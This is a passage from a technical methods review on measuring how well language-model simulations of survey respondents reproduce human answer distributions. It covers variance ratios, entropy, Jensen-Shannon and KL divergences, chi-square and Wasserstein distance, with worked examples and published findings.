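In three of the four, the typical item has only half to two thirds of the human spread. Peng and colleagues also found that the digital twins varied less than the people on 154 of the Megastudy's full set of 164 outcomes. The difference was statistically significant on 140 of those 154, even after a strict correction for running many tests.

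The ANES result differs from the others, and it rests on four items, two of which have variance ratios below 1. It comes from GPT-3, which predates the assistant training that Jang and colleagues blame for flattening. However, four items are too few to support that explanation, and they differ from the thermometer questions on which ChatGPT did badly.

The median ratio also depends heavily on how researchers build the simulation. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) compares several versions of the Twin-2K-500 twins, with medians from 0.49 to 0.95. The Gemini 2.5 Flash twins had the highest median but were still less varied than people on 83% of the questions. One version based on GPT-4.1 had a median of 0.49, but its ratio was below 1 on only 68% of the questions, so its answers were far too uniform on many questions and at least as varied as people's on about a third. A median alone would not show this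 mixture, and an average could be more misleading, since ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 on two questions average to 1.

*SYN-DIGITS* reports a median ratio of 0.76 for twins built with GPT-4.1-mini and plain-text personas, while Ahn and colleagues report 0.58 for the same design. The results probably differ because the two papers include different questions. Ratios from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the questions are the same.

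*Seeing Is Not Perceiving* concludes that shrinkage seems to be inherent in simulated consumers. All 12 combinations it tested had variance ratios below 1, and those without added evidence about real consumers were all below 0.5. Adding such evidence raised GPT-5.4-mini's ratio a little, from 0.34 to 0.40 in one format and from 0.35 to 0.49 in another.

"Inherent" is too strong, though, because both the model and the persona make a large difference. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 Americans who had each given a two-hour interview. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's current models. Its median SD ratios were:

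| Type of question | Demographic facts only | Interview and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes (General Social Survey) | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Personality | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Economic games | 0.26 | 0.55 |

Richer personas restored much of the missing spread in attitudes and personality, but even with a full interview, the model's choices in games about sharing and trust varied only about half as much as people's. More varied answers do not necessarily come from a better model. The older GPT-4o, given only demographic facts, showed little compression on the attitude questions but matched people's own answers on them 56% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude.

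### Inflated effects and undersized studies

Compressed spread does practical harm when researchers use a simulation to plan an experiment. They usually express the expected effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If a simulator gets both means right but has an SD ratio of 0.63, as in the Megastudy, d will be about 1.6 times too large (1/0.63).

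The number of people an experiment needs is proportional to 1/d², so a sample size calculated from the same simulator's responses would be 0.63² ≈ 0.40 times the right size. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7/d² people. A true effect of 0.30 requires 174 people per group. The simulated effect would be 0.48, which gives 69 per group. With that sample, the real experiment would have only about a 42% chance of detecting the effect.

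Bisbee and colleagues asked how many people a survey would need to show that Americans who identify with a party had become more polarised since 2012, measured by how much warmer they feel towards their own side than towards the other. In the real data, the change was 7.8 points with a standard deviation of 31.4. In ChatGPT's ratings, it was 12.5 points with a standard deviation of 16.1. A 99% chance of detecting the change would require 33 people based on ChatGPT's figures, but about 300 based on the real ones.

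Narrow spread and an exaggerated change both contributed to that gap. ChatGPT's standard deviation was about half the human one, which cuts the sample size to roughly a quarter. Its change was 1.6 times too large, which cuts the sample size further, to about 40% of that quarter.

Park, Zou and colleagues separated the same two causes in simulations of five published experiments. Simulated effects were typically 8.2 times as large as the human effects with demographic personas, and 4.9 times as large with interviews and survey answers. In an experiment on how perceived intent affects blame, the effect among people was 0.41, which requires 94 participants per condition. In the demographic simulation, it was 2.52, which requires four.

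Smaller spread accounted for 54% of the inflation in effect sizes with demographic personas, but only 36% to 38% with the richer ones. These shares are on a logarithmic scale because the effects of smaller spread and exaggerated group differences multiply. If an effect is inflated fivefold and the share is 37%, smaller spread contributes a factor of about 1.8 and exaggerated group differences a factor of about 2.8.

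A researcher who knows the human standard deviation from an earlier survey can divide by that instead of the simulated one. This removes the factor of 1.8 but leaves the factor of 2.8. The correction is still well worth making, because d becomes meaningless as the simulated spread approaches zero. In another of the five experiments, all 513 simulated respondents in one condition chose a particular option, but only one of the 539 in the other condition did. This gave a d of 32.4, compared with 0.33 among people. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu had a similar result with GPT-3.5. In a study where people see a high-priced item from a cheap category as a more generous gift than a low-priced item from an expensive category, the effect was 9.25 for the model and 0.78 for people.

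### A ceiling on variance

On a scale with fixed ends, the variance cannot be just any number. If the scale runs from a to b, then (x − a)(b − x) is never negative for any answer x. Averaging this product over all respondents and rearranging gives, for answers with mean m:

variance ≤ (m − a)(b − m)

The variance reaches this limit only when every answer is at one end of the scale or the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, the limit is 4 when the mean is 3, but only 1.75 when the mean is 4.5. Suppose human answers have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a simulator's answers have a mean of 4.5. The simulator's standard deviation cannot exceed 1.32, so its SD ratio cannot exceed 0.88, however divided its respondents are. Part of the apparent compression is therefore due to bias in the simulator's mean.

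In *Sidelining the Mean*, Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues propose measuring variability relative to the maximum possible for the observed mean. Mestdagh (2017) derives that maximum in a supplement. In the invented example, H has 92% of the largest standard deviation possible for a mean of 3, and simulator C has 91% of the largest possible for a mean of 3.6. The ratio of C to H is therefore 0.99 rather than 0.94, so nearly all of C's shortfall comes from its shifted mean. Simulator A has the same mean as H, so its ratio stays at 0.39.

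Yes-or-no questions are the extreme case, because the share p who say yes completely determines the variance, p(1 − p). If 60% of people and 95% of simulated respondents say yes, the SD ratio is 0.44. If the shares are 90% and 70%, it is 1.53. In both cases, the ratio adds no information to the two percentages. When a paper mixes such items with rating scales, its SD ratio partly measures bias rather than spread.

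### Items with no variance at all

A summary can omit the items whose spread is most compressed. When Ahn and colleagues calculated the median for SocSci210, they excluded 28 of the 556 outcomes, on which the model gave every respondent the same answer. Including them would hardly have changed the median, since they were only 5% of the total.

In other data the exclusion could matter a lot. Suppose a simulator has ratios of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 on six items and gives the same answer every time on four more, which makes their ratios 0. The median is 0.75 without those four items and 0.55 with them. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu could not analyse a similar proportion of their studies, six of 14. In one of the six, GPT-3.5 described itself as maximally conservative in 1,026 of 1,030 runs. In another, it preferred a kiss from a film star to $50 in all 1,040 runs. The number of items with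 zero variance should therefore always appear beside the median.

### Spread from the wrong source

Peng and colleagues propose comparing standard deviations as a benchmark for future digital twins, and suggest that twins with human-like spread would have overcome the problem of uniformity. Although a low ratio is good evidence of that problem, a ratio near 1 is only weak evidence that it has been solved, because random noise also produces spread. Simulator B, whose answers look random, has a ratio of 0.77, which is higher than the median in three of the four datasets above. In the Megastudy, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 raised its median ratio from 0.63 to 0.93, but Ahn and colleagues found that it also moved the item means further from the human ones.

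Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, adds noise but may not increase the spread of responses much. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found that the spread of simulated attitudes to AI changed only modestly when they varied the temperature between 0.2 and 1.0.

Differences between personas can also produce spread that is still wrong. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) collected 20 answers from each of 31 models for each of 30 real people. On an item about change, the human answers had a standard deviation of 0.83, compared with 0.55 for a typical model once the 20 answers for each persona were averaged. Repeated answers for the same persona barely differed, so nearly all the variation was between personas. But much of it followed a single persona entry, the person's statement of how relevant the changes were to them. The models generally answered as if anyone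 who found the changes irrelevant also disliked change. GPT-5.4-mini's mean of 1.99 was close to the human 2.07, but its standard deviation across personas was just 0.07.

### What goes into the standard deviation

Pooling answers from different times can hide compression. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) compares simulated finance chiefs with 93 quarters of a real survey about economic optimism. Across all individual answers, the standard deviations are 16.2 for the model and 17.6 for people, a ratio of 0.92. Within quarters, the ratio averages 0.75. The pooled ratio is higher because the simulated average swung more from quarter to quarter than the human one, with a standard deviation of 9.5 compared with 6.7, and the excess made up for most of the missing disagreement within quarters. Pooling social groups can hide compression within each group in the same way.

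Even when calculated correctly for one item at one time, a variance ratio doesn't measure shape, since a distribution with one peak can have the same variance as one with two. Researchers can try to correct a low ratio by stretching the simulated answers away from their mean until the standard deviation matches that of the human answers, but this works only if the simulated distribution is a shrunken copy of the human one.

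Ahn and colleagues used skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, to test whether the twins' answers differed from the human answers only in mean and spread. They rescaled the human answers to each Megastudy item to match the mean and spread of the twins' answers, then rounded them back to the original scale. Across items, the skewness of these rescaled answers correlated at 0.75 with that of the original human answers. The correlation for the twins' own answers was only 0.40, so their distributions had the wrong shape as well as the wrong width. Simulator A is an extreme example of this mismatch in shape. Matching H's standard deviation would require stretching its answers by a factor of about 2.5. The 60% of answers at 3 would not move, and answers of 2 or 4 would land beyond the ends of the scale.

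## Entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence: measures that ignore the order of answers

Entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) use only the share of respondents who choose each answer, whereas the standard deviation also depends on the numbers assigned to the answers. Entropy and JSD therefore also work for items whose answers have no natural order and for options such as "Not sure" that lie outside a scale. Entropy describes the variety within one distribution, and JSD measures how much two distributions differ.

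### Entropy and the effective number of answers

Entropy is high when respondents divide evenly among the options and low when they crowd onto a few:

entropy = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An option that nobody chooses adds nothing to the sum. Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and highest when all K options are equally popular. The maximum is log₂ K, which is 1 bit for two options, 2 bits for four and 2.32 bits for five. Some papers divide by this maximum to get a normalised entropy between 0 and 1.

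Entropy in bits is easier to picture when converted into an effective number of answers, the number of equally popular options that would give the same entropy. It equals 2 raised to the power of the entropy. An even split between two options gives 2 effective answers, and a 90% to 10% split gives 1.4.

| | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of answers | Ratio to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (humans) | 1.83 | 3.5 | – |
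| Simulator A | 1.56 | 2.9 | 0.83 |
| Simulator B | 2.32 | 5.0 | 1.41 |
| Simulator C | 1.74 | 3.3 | 0.94 |

Judged by entropy, Simulator A looks only mildly flattened, even though most of its answers are neutral. It keeps 83% of the effective answers because the real public also concentrates on few answers, with 80% of people at the two ends of the scale. Yet it keeps only 39% of the standard deviation. Entropy depends on the sizes of the shares, not on which answers they belong to. The distribution (0.08, 0.40, 0.04, 0.40, 0.08), in which most people hold a mild view, has the same entropy as H.

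Simulator B has the highest possible entropy, well above that of the humans. The goal is to match the human entropy, and a simulator's entropy can be too high or too low.

### Comparing two distributions option by option

A simulator may use the right number of answers but the wrong ones. To detect this, researchers compare the human share p of each option with the simulated share q. The simplest such measure is the total variation distance:

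total variation = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

For the two distributions to match, at least 76% of Simulator A's respondents would have to change their answers, compared with 40% of Simulator B's and 15% of Simulator C's.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses the ratios between shares instead of the differences:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / qₖ)

KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Swapping the distributions changes the result. KL(H‖A) is 3.11 bits, mainly because two answers each have a 40% share among people but only a 2% share in A. KL(A‖H) is 2.59 bits, mainly because 60% of A's respondents are neutral, compared with 4% of people.

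JSD removes this asymmetry by comparing each distribution with their average, the mixture M = ½(P + Q):

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

It also equals the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the two distributions:

JSD = entropy(M) − ½ [entropy(P) + entropy(Q)]

If two groups favour different answers, their pooled answers have a higher entropy than the average of the two groups' entropies, and JSD is the difference. The mixture of H and A is (0.21, 0.13, 0.32, 0.13, 0.21), with an entropy of 2.24 bits. The average entropy of H and A is 1.69 bits, so JSD is 0.54 bits, calculated from the unrounded values. In bits, JSD runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

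JSD can also be understood as a guessing game. Someone tosses a coin to choose between H and A, draws one answer from the chosen distribution, and asks you which one it came from. JSD is the average number of bits you learn about the source from the answer. You learn a lot with A, because a neutral answer comes from the simulator 94% of the time and a strongly opposed answer comes from a human 95% of the time. You learn almost nothing if C replaces A.

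| | Total variation | KL(H‖simulator) | KL(simulator‖H) | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 0.76 | 3.11 | 2.59 | 0.54 |
| Simulator B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Simulator C | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Simulator C now scores clearly best on every measure. Simulator A, which tied for the best mean error, scores much worse than Simulator B, which spreads its answers evenly. Even with a JSD of 0.02, C is not safe for every purpose, since a campaign that relied on it would wrongly expect an easy win.

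### Answers that nobody chose

In September 2026, Pew Research Center published one of the largest tests of simulated survey respondents to date. Its researchers built digital twins of people who had answered three surveys of its American Trends Panel between January and April 2026. The three comparisons covered 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 panel members. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, answered for each twin.

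The personas were unusually rich, with demographic facts, voting history and 71 further variables from a 2025 survey of political attitudes. GPT-5.1, in the role of a social scientist, also wrote observations about what each profile implied. Each twin received the same version of the survey as its human counterpart, with the questions and answer options in the same order. The researchers preferred individual twins to estimates for whole groups partly because twins can vary from person to person.

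The simulated results differed from the human ones by 12 percentage points on average. If each answer to a four-option question were off by 12 points, the total variation distance would be 0.24. Pew Research Center found larger errors for some groups, including 15 points for Black adults and 16 for Republicans and people who lean Republican.

On 47% of the questions, at least one option received no simulated answers, which never happened in the human surveys. Pew Research Center found an option with a share below 1% on 66% of the questions in the simulated data, compared with 1% in the human data. Sample size cannot explain this difference, because each simulated respondent was the twin of a real one.

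Three questions about how well a phrase describes President Trump show how these losses affect the measures. The percentages run from "very well" to "not at all well", and the last three columns use the published, rounded figures:

| Phrase | Humans (%) | Simulated (%) | Effective answers, humans | Effective answers, simulated | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good role model | 9, 17, 20, 53 | 0, 9, 42, 49 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
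| Keeps his promises | 16, 22, 21, 40 | 5, 48, 44, 3 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.22 |
| Stands up for what he believes in | 38, 27, 14, 21 | 39, 61, 0, 0 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0.22 |

For "keeps his promises", entropy falls from 1.91 bits for people to 1.40 for their twins, which reduces the effective number of answers from about 3.8 to 2.6. Among people, 56% chose one of the two extreme answers, compared with 8% of twins. For "stands up for what he believes in", the twins still gave the most favourable answer but never gave either unfavourable one. JSD is 0.22 for both items, so it measures how much the twins' answers differ from people's but not in what way.

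The loss can also differ between groups on the same question. Pew Research Center asked whether it is good or bad for the country that some people have fortunes of a billion dollars or more. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 45% said it was bad and 45% said it was neither good nor bad. Among their twins, 86% said it was bad, so the effective number of answers falls from 2.5 to 1.6. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, it hardly changes, from 2.6 to 2.5.

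On opinion questions that offered "not sure", twins chose it 4% of the time and people 16%, according to Pew Research Center, even though the model was told that not knowing was realistic. On 13 factual questions, people were right about half the time and twins about 80% of the time. Twins that did not give the correct answer nearly always said they were not sure, so they almost never expressed the mistaken beliefs that people hold.

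A measure based on the scale alone would leave out "not sure", because it has no place between "agree" and "disagree". Entropy and JSD can include it, but a change in its share may have little effect on the total. Suppose 42% of people favour a policy, 42% oppose it and 16% are unsure, while the simulated shares are 48%, 48% and 4%. JSD is only 0.03, although the unsure share has fallen by three quarters. A researcher who cares about a particular answer should therefore check its share directly.

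### Why older studies found both too little and too much entropy

Early research seemed to disagree about whether language models vary too little or too much. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested nine models on OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys. They recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter of each option instead of collecting repeated answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model trained with human feedback, typically put more than 99% of the probability on one option, which is close to one effective answer.

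In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models and also used the probabilities of the answer letters. Averaged over different orders of the options, the models' answers had higher entropy than those of any human population in the comparison. On average, the answers were no closer to the census results than to a uniform distribution, which gives every option the same share. Even GPT-4, the most human-like model, was closer to the census than to the uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

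Averaging over orders explains much of the difference. Many models favour the option labelled A, regardless of its content. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues illustrate the averaging with the question of whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. With "Yes" as option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. With "No" as option A, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. After rescaling, the probability of "Yes" is 88% in one order and 16% in the other, and the average is 52%. Each prompt produces a fairly confident answer, with an entropy of 0.5 to 0.6 bits, but the average is close to even, with an entropy of nearly 1 bit.

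This is not the whole explanation, since Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they changed the order of the options. The models and questions also differed. The near-uniform pattern was clearest in base models, which have had no training as assistants, while the 99% figure comes from one heavily tuned model. Models can also easily exceed human entropy on census questions, because nearly everyone gives the same answer to some of them. For example, few people have given birth in the past year, so even a slightly uncertain model's answers vary more than the public's.

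Neither finding is a good guide to current simulated respondents, which usually have personas and give answers instead of probabilities. For these, the evidence points mostly to too little variety. Ahn and colleagues calculated the effective number of answers for the four datasets they used to measure spread:

| Dataset | Median ratio of effective answers, simulated to human | Items with fewer effective answers than among humans | Median SD ratio |
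|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 0.70 | 99.2% | 0.63 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.57 | 93.9% | 0.58 |
| SocSci210 | 0.49 | 95.0% | 0.49 |
| ANES | 0.85 | 75.0% | 0.99 |

The two ratios mostly agree, but entropy detects some losses that the standard deviation misses. In the Megastudy, the simulations had fewer effective answers than the human data on 132 of the 133 items, but a smaller standard deviation on only 126. On at least six items, the simulated answers were therefore at least as widely spread as the human ones but had fewer effective answers. The simulated ANES answers have nearly the same median spread as the human ones but 15% fewer effective answers, although that result again rests on four items.

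Some newer simulations lose more entropy. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated psychiatric patients with real respondents who had the same total score on a questionnaire. The maximum entropy for each item is 2 bits, which corresponds to four equally popular answers. Average entropy was 0.29 to 0.73 bits for the models (roughly 1.2 to 1.7 effective answers) and 1.15 to 1.51 bits for people (roughly 2.2 to 2.8). Because the total scores match, a difference in how ill the two groups are cannot explain the gap.

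### When a low divergence reflects the group

Researchers also use these measures to ask which people a model's answers most resemble. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared an Anthropic model with people in many countries on 2,556 survey questions. Similarity was defined as 1 minus the square root of JSD. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

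Even the closest match could hide a large loss of variety. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, but 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

When asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the model gave answers that were more similar overall to that country's, sometimes by relying on a stereotype. Answering as a Russian, it gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable and 0.5% to the answer that it is acceptable. Among real Russians, about 31% said it was unacceptable and 42% said it was acceptable.

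Rankings of this kind have a further weakness. If a simulator gives all K options the same share, its KL divergence from a group depends only on the group:

KL(group‖uniform) = log₂ K − entropy(group)

For the divided public H, this is 2.322 − 1.826 = 0.496 bits. For a group with an entropy of 2.2 bits, it would be 0.12 bits. The simulator would seem to represent the second group much better, although it has no information about either.

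Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, across the census, the American opinion surveys and the international surveys, models looked most similar to the groups whose answers were spread most evenly across the options. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched lower-income people, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Those groups had the most nearly uniform answers in their categories. A claim that a model represents one group better than another therefore needs a comparison with a uniform guess.

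### SimBench and the uniform baseline

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, built that comparison into the score. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices, and asks models to predict the response distribution of a group of people:

score = 100 × [1 − TV(human, simulated) / TV(human, uniform)]

Here TV is the total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. In the invented example, C scores 62.5, B scores 0 and A scores −90. The real benchmark divides by the average for the whole dataset, because an item on which people are evenly split would otherwise require division by zero.

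The best of the 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.80 on average, so its errors were about 59% as large as those of a uniform guess. Ten models scored below 0. The average hides wide differences between tasks. Claude scored 67.2 on OpinionQA but −38.2 on one of the two sets of moral dilemmas, where a uniform guess would have done better.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with versions tuned to follow instructions. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree. The benefit shrank as human entropy rose, and above a normalised entropy of about 0.8, tuning made the predictions worse. The paper reports a correlation of −0.942 between human entropy and the benefit of tuning, but this is based on averages for groups of questions. The benefit is less predictable for a single question.

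If base models tend towards uniform answers, as the census study found, they will be nearly right whenever people are evenly divided, which may explain part of the pattern. The researchers also measured the two kinds of model differently, reading letter probabilities from base models but asking tuned models to state percentages.

Hu and colleagues trace the pattern to the two directions of KL divergence. The initial training of a language model reduces KL(data‖model), which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something common in the data. Later training with human feedback reduces a divergence of the form KL(model‖target), which allows a model to leave out some good answers if it concentrates on others. For the public H, if every simulated respondent strongly opposes the law, KL(H‖simulator) is infinite because the simulator never gives the other answers. KL(simulator‖H)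 is only 1.32 bits, about half the figure for Simulator A, so it ranks a simulator that keeps one camp and omits the other above one that produces a false neutral majority.

*SimBench* found that larger models generally scored higher, but later evidence suggests that more capable models do not always simulate populations better. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on social science experiments. All three distorted the human response distributions more than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a weaker model. In one experiment, each of the three gave identical answers within a condition. Chiron, a model adapted to predict human behaviour, had a normalised distribution error of 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the others.

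The two results are compatible if stating percentages and playing individual respondents are different skills. *BehaviorBench* (2026) finds that general-purpose models tend to be more accurate when they state the distribution directly, much as Dillion and colleagues found with moral ratings. Models trained on behavioural data tend to do better when they simulate individuals. A good *SimBench* score for a tuned model is therefore evidence that the model can describe human disagreement, but weaker evidence that a thousand personas will reproduce that disagreement.

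### When JSD and chi-square rank models differently

Even measures that all ignore order can disagree about which model is best. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, asked six models to reproduce a survey of 20 practitioners who handle alarms in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Each model generated a whole group of respondents at once and repeated the task ten times. By JSD, the models looked close to the humans and to one another. Chi-square divergence gave what the paper calls a "markedly different ranking" and revealed large mismatches for most models:

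χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (pₖ − qₖ)² / qₖ

In the paper's version for yearly surveys, P is the simulated distribution and Q is the human one. Dividing by the human share makes errors on rare answers count heavily. If 1% of people and 5% of simulated respondents choose an option, that option adds 0.16 to the total. If the shares are 40% and 44%, the same four-point error adds only 0.004.

This is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose people's answers to a three-option item are (0.50, 0.49, 0.01):

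| | Simulated shares | JSD | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong balance between the common answers | 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.16 |
| Too many rare answers | 0.47, 0.46, 0.07 | 0.019 | 0.36 |

JSD favours the simulator with too many rare answers, and χ² favours the other simulator. The better choice depends on the use. Predicting a vote requires an accurate balance between the common answers, while estimating how often a rare security problem occurs requires an accurate frequency for the rare answer.

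Giarimpampa and colleagues also attribute their result to the models giving too much weight to rare options. This is the opposite of the missing answers in the Pew surveys. One possible reason is that each model was told to represent diverse viewpoints and produced answers for an entire group in one reply, instead of answering as one person at a time.

Chi-square in this form is a poor test for missing answers. An option that no simulated respondent chooses adds only q²/q = q to the total, where q is the human share. If 1% of people give an answer, a simulation that never gives it adds 0.01, while one that gives it 5% of the time adds 0.16.

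The change in ranking is also better evidence than the drop in the scores, because the study's two scores, 1 − JSD and 1/(1 + χ²), are on different scales. Simulator B would score 0.87 on the first and 0.45 on the second for the same answers. With only 20 humans, each person accounts for 5% of the reference distribution, so the shares of rare answers are very uncertain.

### Zero shares, logarithms and square roots

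Small samples cause a further problem for measures that divide by an answer's share of responses. If 5% of all practitioners would choose a given answer, there is a 36% chance that nobody in a random sample of 20 will choose it (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If nobody in the sample chooses it but a simulated respondent does, χ²(simulator‖human) and KL(simulator‖human) are both infinite. KL(human‖simulator) is infinite whenever the simulator omits an answer that some people give, which flattened simulators often do.

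A common remedy is to replace zeros with a small share, but the result depends on the share chosen. For "stands up for what he believes in", where two simulated shares round to zero, KL(human‖simulator) is about 2.3 bits if each becomes 0.001 and 4.6 bits if each becomes 0.00001. JSD stays at about 0.22 and needs no replacement, because the mixture contains every answer that either group uses. Total variation also needs no replacement.

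The entropy value also depends on the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats instead of bits, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. The effective number of answers is then e, rather than 2, raised to the power of the entropy. This number is the same in either base, as long as the researcher uses one base for both steps.

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) leaves the unit of its entropies unclear. It gives the maximum entropy on a seven-point scale as log₂ 7 = 1.95, but log₂ 7 is 2.81, and 1.95 is the natural logarithm of 7. On one set of questions about planning for the future, simulated respondents with survey-based personas had an entropy of 1.42, which means 4.1 effective answers if the unit is nats and 2.7 if it is bits. The comparison between personas still holds, because changing the unit multiplies every entropy by the same factor, but a comparison with another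 paper could be badly wrong.

JSD has the same problem, with a maximum of 1 in bits and 0.69 in nats. Some papers also take its square root, usually under the name Jensen-Shannon distance:

| | JSD (bits) | JSD (nats) | Square root of JSD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Simulator B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Simulator C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Some papers use "JSD" for the Jensen-Shannon divergence and others use it for the square root. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) and *CultureBank* (2024) both include the square root in their definitions. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) leaves it out, as do Giarimpampa and colleagues. Simulator B's similarity to H is 0.87 without the root and 0.64 with it.

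Taking the square root of the JSD never changes how simulators rank on a single item, but it can change how they rank when scores are averaged across items. Suppose one simulator has a JSD of 0.09 on each of two items, and another has 0 on one and 0.25 on the other. The first has the lower average JSD (0.09 against 0.125), but the second has the lower average square root (0.25 against 0.30).

### Two different errors with the same JSD

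None of these adjustments makes the measures account for which answers are close together. Suppose two new simulators reproduce the public H, except that half of the strong supporters give another answer. In the first, they become mild supporters, giving the distribution (0.40, 0.08, 0.04, 0.28, 0.20). In the second, they become mild opponents, giving (0.40, 0.28, 0.04, 0.08, 0.20).

Supporters and opponents are still level at 48% each in the first simulation, but opponents lead by 68% to 28% in the second. Yet both simulations have the same total variation distance (0.20), JSD (0.07), and KL and chi-square divergences from H. Santurkar and colleagues objected to measures that ignore order for this reason, and scored their models on OpinionQA with the Wasserstein distance instead.

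## Wasserstein distance and its split into location, spread and shape

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least total movement needed to turn one response distribution into another. Moving a share of respondents adds that share, multiplied by the number of steps they travel along the scale, to the total. The distance therefore differs between the two errors that had the same JSD. If half of H's strong supporters (20% of the public) become mild supporters, each moves one step and the distance is 0.20. If they become mild opponents, each moves three steps and the distance is 0.60.

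### Adding the gaps between cumulative distributions

On an ordered scale, nobody needs to search for the cheapest set of moves. The first-order distance, W₁, is the sum of the gaps between the two cumulative distributions, F and G:

W₁ = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|

Each gap is the share of respondents who must cross from one answer to the next. For example, 40% of respondents in H answer 1, but only 2% in Simulator A do, so 38% must cross between 1 and 2.

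| | Between 1 and 2 | Between 2 and 3 | Between 3 and 4 | Between 4 and 5 | W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.32 |
| Simulator B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Simulator C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The result is in scale points, so Simulator A's answers are 1.32 points out of place on average.

Simulator B, whose answers look random, now narrowly beats Simulator C, the only one that keeps both camps. In C, 15% of respondents sit at the wrong end of the scale, and moving them back takes four steps each (0.15 × 4 = 0.60). In B, 56% of respondents are out of place, but only by one step each (0.56 × 1 = 0.56). Moving a tenth of people across the whole scale adds 0.4 to the distance, the same as moving four tenths by one step. This weighting suits someone who wants each answer to be roughly right, but it is a poor fit for studying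 polarisation, because many small moves are enough to level two peaks.

W₁ is never smaller than the mean error, and the two are equal when all the moves go in one direction. Simulator C's mean error is 0.60, the same as its W₁. A and B have no mean error, so their whole distance must come from something other than a wrong average. However, W₁ can equal the mean error even when the spread is wrong. If every simulated respondent strongly supported the law, both would be 2, even though the responses no longer varied.

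### OpinionQA's alignment score

Santurkar and colleagues brought this distance into the study of simulated opinion in 2023. They numbered each question's options 1, 2, 3 and so on, and turned the distance into a score:

alignment = average over questions of [1 − W₁ / (N − 1)]

Here N is the number of options, and N − 1 is the distance between a group whose members all choose the option at one end and a group whose members all choose the option at the other. A score of 1 means the distributions match exactly. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), which presents a method for adapting a model to a group's opinions from a few examples, uses the same score for the same reason. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes it as the standard metric in the field.

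Simulator A scores 0.67, B scores 0.86 and C scores 0.85. A reproduces neither camp, but its score looks respectable because no simulator can score below 0.5 on this item. The largest possible distance from a human distribution is the distance from its mean to the further end of the scale. H has a mean of 3, so the limit is 2 points out of 4. If all the humans had answered 1, the limit would be 4 points and the score could fall to 0. A bad simulator therefore can't get a very low score when the public is divided like this, and B scores 0.86 with a uniform guess.

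### Two opposite faults with the same distance

Suppose half of a public answers 2 and half answers 4. One simulator answers 3 for everyone, which adds no bias but removes all the variety. Another keeps the variety but is biased, placing the split a point too high, at 3 and 5. W₁ is 1 in both cases because every answer has to move one step.

The second-order distance, W₂, can separate the two faults. Both W₁ and W₂ sort the human and simulated answers from lowest to highest and pair them by rank. W₁ is the average gap between paired answers. W₂ is the square root of the average squared gap, so larger gaps count for more. Moving a tenth of people across the whole five-point scale adds 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 to the squared distance, four times as much as moving four tenths of them by one step.

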